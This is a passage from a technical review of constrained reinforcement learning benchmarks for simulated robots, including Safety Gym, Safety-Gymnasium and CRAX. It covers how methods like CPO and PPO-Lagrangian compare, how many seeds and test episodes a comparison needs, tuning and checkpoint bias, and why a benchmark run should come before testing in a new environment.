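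The two studies differed in more than their methods. Ray and colleagues' explanation that their tasks were harder is plausible, but they did not test it by running their code on the old tasks. Safety Gym includes a circle-running task similar to one from 2017, but it is only for debugging and is not part of the published comparison.

Tuning may also have made CPO look worse than it is. Ray and colleagues chose settings by hand for each class of algorithm and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. Their version of CPO also lacked the failure predictor described earlier, which could have hurt its results too.

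Chance is a less likely explanation. Three seeds are too few to conclude much about a single task, but the figures for all 18 tasks are averages over 54 runs per method, and the difference is very large. Bias against CPO also seems unlikely, since one of the researchers invented it.

Later results from Safety-Gymnasium mostly support the finding about CPO. Ji and colleagues compared three separately written versions of CPO, including OpenAI's, on two goal tasks and two button tasks. CPO's average cost was over the limit in all 12 cases, and TRPO-Lagrangian from the same library always had a lower cost. An error in OpenAI's code therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the size of the excess did depend on the code, with CPO's cost ranging from 1.6 to 3.3 times the limit on the easier button task with the Point robot.

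The evidence in favour of Lagrangian methods is weaker. On the 20 easier navigation tasks, Ji and colleagues' versions of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit 12 times, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it six times. CPO stayed within the limit on all six speed tasks, which fits the idea that cluttered arenas cause it to exceed the limit.

In GUARD, where the target cost was zero, CPO and a closely related method kept most of TRPO's reward but were generally less safe than Lagrangian methods, especially with complicated robots. These results agree with those from 2019 but are not fully independent of them, since GUARD builds on Safety Gym and on a code library that Achiam wrote.

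Together, these studies are good evidence that CPO often exceeds the limit when a robot has to navigate among hazards, but they don't show that a Lagrangian method will reliably stay within it. CRAX does not settle the matter, because Tomilin and colleagues did not include CPO.

### Walking and caution together

PPO learned to walk with the Doggo robot and earned high rewards, but the two Lagrangian methods earned almost nothing. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because Doggo's training runs lasted 100 million steps, ten times as long as those of the other robots.

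The same methods did much better with the easier robots. PPO-Lagrangian kept about 35% of PPO's reward with Point and 37% with Car. Since ordinary learning worked with Doggo and constrained learning worked with the other two, the failure came from combining walking with avoiding hazards.

Ray and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that a robot that hasn't learned to walk stumbles into hazards before it has earned much reward. If the penalty for cost rises at this stage, the robot may learn to stay put and never discover how to walk safely. CPO avoided this outcome and kept 55% of PPO's reward, but it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did.

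Safety-Gymnasium includes a task in which the Doggo robot runs around a circle and incurs a cost only when it crosses a boundary. On the easier version, PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method, earned 77% of PPO's reward with an average cost of 11.5. So a constrained method can learn to make this robot walk when the dangers are at the edge of the arena instead of scattered across it.

On the easier goal task, which does have scattered hazards, PPO-Lagrangian again had almost no success. Its reward was 2.0, compared with 43.1 for PPO, and its cost was zero. CPO's reward was 12.7 at a cost of 12.4, the highest reward of any method within the limit. This is the reverse of its 2019 record with the same robot, although the code and settings were different. CPO's Safety Gym average is therefore not a good reason to rule it out for a walking robot.

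### The rankings in *CRAX*

The *CRAX* comparison of June 2026 is much larger than the 2019 comparison. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO and seven constrained methods on eight tasks, each at three levels. They used ten seeds instead of three, and every run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the runs for Safety Gym's Point robot.

A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among methods whose average cost is below 25. A method's safe share is the percentage of tasks on which its cost was below 25.

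| Method | Wins, level 1 | Wins, level 2 | Wins, level 3 | Total wins | Safe share, level 1 | Safe share, level 2 | Safe share, level 3 | Safe share, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
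| PPO (ignores cost) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PID version | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| PPO minus cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |

P3O won most often, eight times, but exceeded the limit on seven of the 24 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably, exceeding it only once, but often earned less reward as a result. On the level 2 goal task, it earned a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, less than a third of the limit, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6.

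The best method also depends on the kind of task. FOCOPS performed best at all three levels of the block-pushing task but did badly when a robot had to walk or run forward. It earned 877 on the level 1 path task, compared with P3O's 9,137, and 0.4 on the level 1 spider task, compared with P3O's 16.6. CRPO performed best on the first two levels of a task in which the Point robot drives in a circle but exceeded the limit at every level of the humanoid speed task.

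The sharp cut-off at 25 also affects the rankings. At level 3, CRPO exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks, but on four of these its cost was between 25.0 and 25.9. With a cut-off of 26, CRPO would have been safe on seven of the eight. Across all levels, its wins would have risen from three to five, and FOCOPS's would have fallen from six to five.

Some wins mean very little because the winning method never learned the task. In the hardest version of the spider task, the robot must keep four of its six feet off the ground. P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while PPO, which ignored the restriction, earned 15.6. PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, FOCOPS and CRPO also stayed within the limit, with rewards of about zero. All five counted as safe without learning to walk, much like PPO-Lagrangian with Doggo.

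PPO was a weak baseline on the level 2 goal task, where it earned 30.0, compared with 73.3 for FOCOPS. This may be because level 2 introduces solid obstacles, and an agent that has learned to avoid them because of their cost may also get stuck less often.

Higher levels aren't always harder, either. FOCOPS's reward on this task was about twice as high at level 2 as at level 1, although the goals were smaller. Level 2 adds eight solid obstacles but reduces the number of hazards that the robot can drive through from 12 to 8, which may make the cost limit easier to meet. A tester who wants to know how a method copes with increasing difficulty should check what changes between levels.

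Rankings can also change with the settings, as in the earlier block-pushing example. A method's record on tasks like the new one is therefore a better guide than its total number of wins, provided the tester has the resources to tune the method.

The seven constrained methods in the table learn only from fresh experience. Ray and colleagues thought that methods that store past experience might learn with fewer unsafe events. Tomilin and colleagues tested one such method, a Lagrangian version of SAC, on four level 1 tasks. It stayed within the limit on all four. Its reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on two tasks, including the humanoid height task (4,988 against 2,719), and lower on the other two. In a separate speed test, plain SAC ran at a third of PPO's speed. The task results are final scores, so they don't show whether storing experience reduced violations during training.

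### Learning from camera images

In most of these experiments, the agent receives a list of numbers that already identifies the dangers. Safety Gym's simulated lidar, a distance sensor, gives separate readings for each kind of object, which the program normally calculates from the objects' true positions. A real robot would first have to work out from its sensors which objects are dangerous.

To make the problem more realistic, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on level 1 of all eight tasks, using 64 by 64 pixel colour images as input. One set of agents used a camera mounted on the robot, and another used a camera that viewed the robot from outside.

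On five of the tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images. PPO failed even without a constraint, so these results don't show how the methods handle cost. With Doggo, by contrast, agents had trouble only when Ray and colleagues added a constraint.

The other three tasks, all with the Point robot, are more informative. Every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with the usual list of numbers, and even less with the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block.

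Images also made the cost limit harder to meet, particularly with the outside camera, and results varied more between seeds. The constrained methods gave up reward but still did not reliably stay within the limit. Good results with the usual sensor readings are therefore weak evidence that a method will be safe on a robot that relies on a camera.

### What the suites leave out

Nearly all of these tasks involve simulated robots. SafeOR-Gym, which covers industrial planning problems, is one of the few exceptions. Ray and colleagues based Safety Gym on practical problems in robotics but say its tasks are not exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues warn that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over to complex real systems, and they leave tests on physical robots to future work. CRAX's physics engine does not yet support every collision type that the ordinary version does, which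 limits the situations it can represent.

The tasks also leave out people, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not fully cover the safety needs of people who work alongside machines. A gremlin can test whether a robot avoids a moving object, but it doesn't step aside or reach for the same tool, as a person might.

The main comparisons use a single limit on average cost. GUARD also limits the average, but sets its target at zero instead of 25. Tomilin and colleagues note that they did not test other kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode.

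A single limit also hides which dangers the robot ran into. Safety Gym records a separate cost for each kind of danger, but Ray and colleagues combined them in their experiments, so any unsafe step has a cost of 1. Brushing against a vase counts the same as hitting a gremlin, which is a moving object, and doing both in one step still counts as 1. An engineer who could tolerate 25 knocks against a box but no contact with a moving object would need two limits, and the published scores don't show how well any method would meet both.

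## How many runs and how much tuning a comparison needs

The *CRAX* ranking is based on ten seeds, 128 test episodes per policy and one set of hyperparameters per method. It might change if someone trained the same methods again, tested the policies on more episodes or chose other hyperparameters. Each of these possibilities has to be checked separately. More test episodes give a more accurate score for one trained policy, but they don't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy.

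### Training seeds

A seed usually fixes the network's initial weights, the random part of the agent's actions and the order of the layouts. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that graphics processors also introduce small variations, and calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

With several seeds, experimenters usually report the average score and a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. For $n$ seeds, the interval extends on each side of the average by

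$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the seeds' scores. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$, from Student's t distribution, allows for the fact that a few runs give a poor estimate of $s$. It is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for 20. If $s$ stays the same, this half-width falls from $9.0s$ at two seeds to $2.5s$ at three, $1.2s$ at five, $0.7s$ at ten and $0.5s$ at 20. The first few extra seeds therefore help far more than later ones.

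Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and their seven constrained methods with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks, and expressed the half-width of each interval as a percentage of the average score. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the half-width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With three seeds, the intervals around the training curves overlapped for most of training, so the order of the methods was unclear.

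The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% for the goal and circle tasks but about 30% for the pushing, spider and path tasks. For the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether. Some of these percentages may exaggerate the uncertainty, because they are calculated by dividing by an average that can be close to zero. For example, FOCOPS's average reward on the spider task was only 0.4.

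A narrow interval can also be misleading. On the pushing and reaching-arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs had similar scores by chance. This is likely when training fails only occasionally, since a few runs may all succeed and score similarly. If one run in five fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 51% with three seeds, 33% with five, 11% with ten and 1% with 20.

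### Summarising runs without hiding failures

Much of the current practice for summarising runs comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see how much the results of a typical experiment would vary. Most earlier studies on this benchmark had used three or five runs and compared median scores across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable medians needed about 50 to 100 runs.

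"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the median. The experimenter rescales scores so that tasks are comparable, pools all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. A few tasks with huge scores can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median doesn't change even if a method scores zero on nearly half the tasks. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

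They recommend the bootstrap for calculating the interval. If there are ten runs per task, a program draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does this separately for each task, recalculates the interquartile mean, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. On the Atari games, this worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

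The bootstrap is weaker on a single task, where scores can't be pooled across tasks. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and none can contain a score worse than the worst of the three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default because it makes fewer assumptions about how scores are distributed. The paper suggests Student's t when the scores fit that method's assumptions, since the bootstrap generally needs more data to give a tight interval.

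The more intervals a comparison includes, the more likely it is that some will miss the true value by chance, a problem *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also raises. Testing seven constrained methods on 24 combinations of task and level gives 168 average rewards, so about eight of their 95% intervals should miss the true value even if every interval is sound. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals, which here reduces it from 5% to 0.03% and makes each interval much wider.

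The interquartile mean discards the worst runs, which is a serious drawback when measuring safety. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and eight runs finish with costs of 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 24, 200 and 220. The interquartile mean is 23.25, which is within the limit even though a quarter of the runs produced dangerous policies. The ordinary mean is 69.25, which exceeds the limit.

The same thing happens with real results. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight methods on a simulated drone that had to fly a loop without rising above a three-metre ceiling. Their own method, PS2-RL, adjusts each action so that a backup controller can still bring the drone to a safe state. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The table gives, for four of the methods, the share of episodes in which the drone never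 crossed the ceiling. The penalty version of SAC subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step.

| Method | All episodes | Interquartile mean of seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% |
| SAC with a large penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CPO looks safer by its interquartile mean than by the share of all episodes that crossed the ceiling, and at least one of its ten policies crossed it in every episode. The interquartile mean also leaves out the penalty version's few violations. It summarizes reward well, but a safety comparison should also report the worst seed.

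### Test episodes

Even for a single policy, a short test can miss rare violations. Suppose a policy breaks a safety rule in a fraction $p$ of episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the violation rate after a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

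If a policy completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate per episode is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. If the true rate were higher than this, a test with no violations would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 26% after 10 episodes without a violation, 2.3% after 128 and 0.3% after 1,000. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

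The bound also implies a maximum average cost. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and episodes last 1,000 steps, no episode can have a cost above 1,000. After 128 clean episodes, the average cost is therefore at most about 23, even if every unseen failure has a cost of 1,000. This is just under the usual limit of 25. After ten clean episodes, the average cost could still be as high as 259.

The calculation assumes that the test episodes are independent samples of the conditions the policy will face. If a policy always makes the same choices, running it 128 times on one fixed layout gives no more information than running it once.

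A bound on the violation rate applies to the policies tested, not to the method that trained them. PS2-RL's ten trained policies had no violations in 10,000 episodes, which bounds their average violation rate at 0.03%. But ten policies are only ten observations of the training method, so the bound on how often it would produce a policy that fails such a test is 26%. Yun and colleagues don't rely on this count alone, because they also prove that PS2-RL is safe if its model of the drone is accurate, but most constrained methods have no such proof.

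Longer tests can't make up for too few seeds when scores are averaged, either. If a method's policies differ in their true average cost with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and the episodes of one policy differ with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, then the standard error of the overall average from $n$ seeds and $m$ episodes per seed is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}.$$

With $\sigma_p = 10$ and $\sigma_e = 50$, three seeds with 128 test episodes each give a standard error of 6.3. Testing each seed on 1,000 episodes reduces it only to 5.8, while using ten seeds with 128 episodes each reduces it to 3.5.

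*TANDEM* (2026), a study of several agents learning together, makes the opposite trade-off. It compares one trained policy per method on 100 test episodes, and every method uses the same random seed, 42. *TANDEM* acknowledges that its comparisons hold only for that seed, so they don't show which method would usually perform best. Agarwal and colleagues object to fixed seeds for this reason, and add that a particular seed may suit some methods better than others.

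However, *TANDEM*'s use of separate layouts is worth copying. Unlike Safety Gym, it uses different layouts for training, progress checks during training and the final test, so no policy can score well by memorising the test layouts.

### How settings change a ranking

In *CRAX*, changing PPO's clip, a setting that keeps each update small, reordered the methods on the block-pushing task. The clip was 0.3 in the main comparison. Tomilin and colleagues varied it on three level 1 tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip, so it has one score per task.

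| Method | Goal, 0.3 | Goal, 0.1 | Push, 0.3 | Push, 0.1 | Reach, 0.3 | Reach, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 37.2 | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PID version | 34.0 | 37.3 | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS (no clip) | 36.8 | – | 50.3 | – | 112.9 | – |

With the clip at 0.3, FOCOPS has the highest reward on all three tasks. With the clip at 0.1, the other three methods all have higher rewards than FOCOPS on the goal and pushing tasks, and P3O also has a higher reward on the reaching task. But on the pushing task, P3O's cost is 25.9 and the PID version's is 25.1, so of those three methods, only PPO-Lagrangian, at 24.9, would count as safe under the strict cut-off.

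This comparison is unfair to FOCOPS, because its own settings stayed the same. In runs of 500 million steps, lowering the setting that controls how far each update can move FOCOPS's policy raised its reward on the pushing task from 52.8 to 71.2. It also slightly raised its rewards on the goal and reaching tasks, to 37.9 and 123.7. Those last two rewards are higher than any in the table for the same tasks, although the longer training may have helped. With one setting tuned for each method, FOCOPS is ahead on the goal and reaching tasks and behind on the pushing task.

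Giving every method the same settings can still favour some methods over others. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the bonus for random behaviour from 0.005 to 0.02, the three PPO-based methods improved to between 70 and 75 on the pushing task, while FOCOPS fell from 50.3 to 29.3.

Cost was much less sensitive to settings than reward was. On the goal and pushing tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit by more than 1.5 in only one configuration. Sauté was the exception. On the goal task, raising the discount on its safety budget from 0.95 to 0.999 reduced its cost from 99.8 to 0.2 and its reward from 36.9 to −0.6. Its low safe share in the main comparison may therefore be partly due to its settings, although none of the three discount values tested gave a good result on this task.

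### Luck in tuning

Some apparent improvements from tuning may be luck. For the PID version's proportional setting, values of 1, 10 and 30 gave rewards of 37.4, 20.8 and 30.1 on the pushing task. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be worst, and with three seeds the differences may be noise. FOCOPS's default settings scored 52.8 in the sweep with three seeds but 64.3 in the main comparison with ten, so part of its rise to 71.2 with tuning may also be chance. The effect of the clip is less likely to be chance, because it is very large, it appears in three methods, and a clip of 0.2 gives rewards in between.

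Trying more settings makes lucky results more likely. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the standard error of each measured average is 5. The top scorer of the ten will look about 7.7 points better than it really is, and the top scorer of 30 about 10 points better. A method tuned over 30 settings can therefore appear to beat an equally good untuned method by chance.

A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget, then retrains each method with its chosen settings on new seeds. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) does both. It tunes each method over 30 trials, with 20 seeds per trial, and the final scores on three of its control tasks come from 100 new training runs. The study's own method has two extra hyperparameters to tune but gets no extra trials.

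This can take 600 training runs per method, which few groups have the resources to do. But tuning can take fewer runs. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) gave automatic search programs a budget of ten full training runs. On two simple control tasks, these programs often found settings that performed as well as the best single run from sweeps that used 125 runs.

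Eimer and colleagues also show why leaving settings at their defaults is risky. They changed hyperparameters one at a time across several algorithms and tasks. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of the 126 cases. Whether PPO learned to control a simulated ant at all could depend on the clip range. The most important hyperparameter also differed between tasks, so experience with one task is a poor guide to what needs tuning on the next.

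Equal tuning budgets are hard to verify because researchers often tune a new method informally while developing it, then run older methods with default or borrowed settings. Yun and colleagues gave their baselines PS2-RL's settings wherever these applied. This kept the network and the training process similar, but it may have contributed to CPO's poor results with the drone.

### One setting for every task, or one for each

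An experimenter can tune each method separately for every task or look for a single setting that works across all of them. Separate tuning measures how well a method can do when someone has the time and data to adjust it, which is more relevant to an engineer who can tune in a good simulator of the new domain. If each tuning run takes place on a real machine and may damage it, it is more relevant to know how well the method does with a single setting, without adjustment for each task.

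Finding a single hyperparameter setting that works across environments requires tuning on several of them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six environments and then tested them on all six. The conclusions varied widely even when each experiment used 100 seeds to choose the settings, and varied more with three seeds. Tuning on four of the six environments saved no computing time overall because it needed so many seeds.

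Retraining with new seeds removes the advantage of a lucky trial, but it doesn't show whether the chosen setting suits other tasks. A clip of 0.1 might be best for pushing blocks and wrong for a walking robot. To test this, the experimenter has to tune on some tasks, such as the goal and pushing tasks, and report scores on others, such as the circle task. If the circle task influenced the choice of setting, its score no longer shows how the setting would do on an unfamiliar task.

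### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. If an experimenter tests many checkpoints and reports the best score, that score is biased for the same reason as the best of many hyperparameter trials. Agarwal and colleagues found this bias in published Atari results. One paper reported that its method, CURL, beat an older method called DER, but it scored CURL using the maximum of several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER did far better than the published CURL result.

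The bias can be extreme when measuring safety. Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that each violate a safety rule in 10% of episodes, and the experimenter tests each one for ten episodes. Each checkpoint has a 35% chance of showing no violations. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint shows no violations is over 99.9%. Even if every checkpoint violates the rule in 30% of episodes, that chance is 44%.

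Yun and colleagues avoid reporting these lucky scores by testing in two stages. They use ten episodes to choose one checkpoint per seed, then run that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes and report the result of that second test. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes has almost no chance of passing the second test. The longer test also catches much rarer failures. The worst policy trained with the large SAC penalty was unsafe in about 2 of its 1,000 episodes, and a policy with that failure rate has a 98% chance of passing a ten-episode test.

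The second stage gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint, but not for the policy at the end of training. If a method's cost swings above and below the limit, selection can pick a checkpoint where the cost was low. This is legitimate if the engineer can also choose a checkpoint before using the policy. If the agent will keep learning on a real machine, the engineer can't go back and choose one, so the scores of successive policies are more informative.

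### What to report

A comparison of constrained methods should state:

- the number of training runs per method and task, with the reward and cost of every run
- how the experimenter calculated each average and interval, and the results of the worst seed
- the number of test episodes per policy, whether the layouts were new, and the upper bound on the violation rate if there were no violations
- the settings tried for each method, including the new one, and how many training runs this took
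- which tasks and seeds the experimenter used for tuning and which for the final test
- whether the scores come from the last policy or a chosen checkpoint, and how the experimenter chose it

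## Why a single new environment is a poor first test

A comparison can report all of this and still be hard to interpret if nobody knows what a good score on the task would be, which is usually the case in a new application. If an engineer skips the benchmarks and trains directly in the new environment because the agent has to work there, the first score will have too many possible explanations.

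### One score, several causes

The argument has three premises:

1. The score of a training run depends on the algorithm, the code, the settings and the environment together.
2. On a benchmark task, an exact calculation or other people's results show roughly what a correct program should score. In a new environment, nobody knows this.
3. Without a reference score, a bad result could come from any of the four, and a good result could come from an easy task instead of a working method.

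It follows that a first run in a new environment can't tell the engineer whether the constrained method works.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that implementation details affected final reward more than the choice between two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. They identified nine details in the standard PPO code that the original description of PPO barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained a simulated humanoid and a walker with every combination of four of these details, choosing the best learning rate for each combination. To compare the algorithms with and without such details, they also added them to TRPO and removed them from PPO.

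The environment also has hidden options. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and a setting determines whether losing one ends the episode. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that this setting can change scores a lot. The setting is off by default in two popular software libraries and on by default in two others.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot makes ten deliveries per episode. On each delivery, it can either cross a lane where people walk, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or take a detour, for a reward of 7 and no cost. The average cost per episode may not exceed 25. The best policy within that limit crosses the lane on an average of 6.25 deliveries per episode and earns an average reward of 88.75.

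The engineer knows none of these numbers and sees only that the trained agent earns 70 at a cost of 0. That may be the best a safe robot can do, the penalty on cost may be too high, or the program may apply the per-episode limit to each step. If the agent instead earns 100 at a cost of 40, the program may not be passing the cost to the learning algorithm, or the multiplier may need more time to rise.

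The argument is about explaining a score, which an engineer doesn't always need to do. If the robot earns a reward of 88 at a cost of 24, and the engineer has checked the cost and tested the policy on enough episodes, the reason it works hardly matters. The reason starts to matter when the engineer lowers the cost limit or moves the shelves and has to train the robot again.

### An agent that does nothing

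Ray and colleagues could see at once that PPO-Lagrangian was failing with the four-legged Doggo robot, because it earned no reward on tasks where PPO earned high rewards. An idle agent can be harder to spot in a new environment, where there may be no known good result to compare it with.

On the *CRAX* task that limits a humanoid's height, the reward at each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stays put for a full 1,000-step episode can therefore collect about 1,000. FOCOPS earned 1,244 at level 2 and CRPO earned 1,420 at level 3, both at a cost below 7. PPO earned over 3,500 at both levels, which suggests that the two constrained agents made little progress. Without that comparison, their results could be mistaken for safe walking.

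An engineer who notices that an agent is idle still has to find out why. The penalty may be too strong, the reward may have the wrong sign, or the agent may have a body that no standard method can control.

### A limit that no policy can meet

If standing still causes no harm, an agent can meet any limit on harm by standing still. A limit can be impossible to meet only when some harm occurs whatever the agent does. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety impossible.

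Suppose people in the warehouse walk so close to the robot, even when it is parked, that the most careful policy has a cost of 30. If the limit is 25, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, much as it does with a limit of zero, and CPO and CRPO use nearly every update to reduce cost. With any of these methods, the robot ends up over the limit with little reward, and the engineer could mistake a correct program for a broken one.

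Earlier results on a benchmark can show that its safety limit is achievable. In *CRAX*, at least one of the eight methods finished within the limit on each of the 24 combinations of task and level. If a new program can't get below the limit of 25 on one of those tasks, the reason isn't that the limit is impossible to meet.

### A wrongly coded cost

The usual software interface for reinforcement learning has no separate field for costs. At each step the environment returns an observation, a reward, a signal for whether the episode has ended, and a dictionary of extra information. Safety Gym puts its costs in the dictionary, with an entry for each kind of danger and one for the total. A program written for ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't read any of these entries, and one that reads only the entry for hazards misses every collision with a moving object.

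If a measurement error makes agents look safer than they are, a tester on Safety Gym has a good chance of noticing, because plain PPO would seem much safer than in its published results. In a new environment, the tester has no published results to compare against.

Suppose the warehouse software should record a cost when a person is within 0.5 metres of the robot, but the sensor reports distances in centimetres. The software then records a cost only when someone is within half a centimetre. The robot crosses the lane on every delivery and earns a reward of 100 at a recorded cost of 0, which looks perfect. Comparing several methods won't expose the mistake, since they all receive the same wrong cost.

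Passing a benchmark can't rule out this error, because the engineer writes the new cost function separately from the benchmark. But it makes the learning code a less likely cause when something seems wrong, so the engineer can check the cost function sooner.

### A limit that does not bind

Two *CRAX* tasks would be especially misleading first tests because plain PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the cost limit of 25 on the easiest level of each. It earned a reward of 5,230 at a cost of 20.2 on the humanoid height task, and 8,262 at a cost of 15.0 on the task in which a two-legged walker steps between hazards. All seven constrained methods also stayed within the limit in both cases, including Sauté, which exceeded it on three quarters of the 24 combinations.

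Suppose the height task were an engineer's new environment, and a bug kept the Lagrange multiplier at zero. The program would be ordinary PPO, and it would pass the test. It would also earn almost twice the reward of the working PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 2,793, so an engineer comparing the two programs would choose the broken one.

That gap is odd, because PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at zero and, according to Tomilin and colleagues, no method exceeded the limit on this task during training. If the multiplier had stayed at zero, PPO-Lagrangian should have done about as well as PPO. One possible explanation is that the program learns from batches of only eight steps, taken from many copies of the environment at once, and compares cost with a limit per step. Some batches could have been over the limit even if whole episodes weren't. Whatever the cause, an engineer who saw the lower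 reward in a new environment would probably assume it was necessary for safety.

The way the cost is calculated may help explain why the walker's limit has no effect. The cost of stepping into a hazard rises with the square of the foot's distance inside the edge, so a foot halfway to the centre adds only a quarter as much cost as a foot at the centre. A limit of 25 therefore allows many shallow missteps.

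The height limit may still constrain an agent that is better at earning reward, since SAC exceeded it. The case that the limit does not bind is stronger for the walker, where P3O earned a reward of 9,137, more than PPO, and its cost was still only 16.2.

### What each combination of results supports

The four cases show why the engineer should have a benchmark result before interpreting one from the new environment. In the table, a method passes a benchmark if it gets close to the known reward and cost on tasks where the limit binds, and it passes in the new environment if it keeps the recorded cost within the limit while earning what seems to be a useful reward.

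| Benchmark | New environment | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The code is probably sound. The method may also be controlling cost in the new environment, if PPO exceeds the limit there and the cost function is correct. |
| Pass | Fail | The settings, the new cost function, the limit or the difficulty of the task are more likely causes than the learning code. |
| Fail | Pass | The new task may be easy, its limit may not bind, or its cost function may miss unsafe events. The policy might still be usable, but the engineer has no good reason to trust the method when retraining. |
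| Fail | Fail | The code or the settings are probably at fault. The new environment may be fine, and the engineer should fix the benchmark run before changing it. |

A method can pass a benchmark and then fail on a new task because it is unsuited to that task, even if nobody made a mistake. CPO did well on its original tasks but exceeded the limit on most of Safety Gym.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a benchmark result can change the interpretation of a failure. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration.

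Suppose a newly written program has a 40% chance of containing a serious fault. The new task is hard, so faulty programs fail it 95% of the time and sound ones 50% of the time. Faulty programs pass the benchmark 10% of the time and sound ones 90% of the time. If the engineer runs only the new task and the program fails, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.38}{0.68} \approx 56\%.$$

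If the program had already passed the benchmark, the chance of a fault after the same failure is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.038}{0.308} \approx 12\%.$$

The same method gives the chance of a fault for every combination:

| Benchmark | New task passed | New task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | 6% | 56% |
| Passed | 0.7% | 12% |
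| Failed | 38% | 92% |

If a program is tested on the new task alone and fails, the chance that it has a fault rises only from 40% to 56%, because sound programs often fail there too. A fault in the program and something about the new task are then about equally likely explanations. If the program had already passed a benchmark, it would make sense to look at the new task first.

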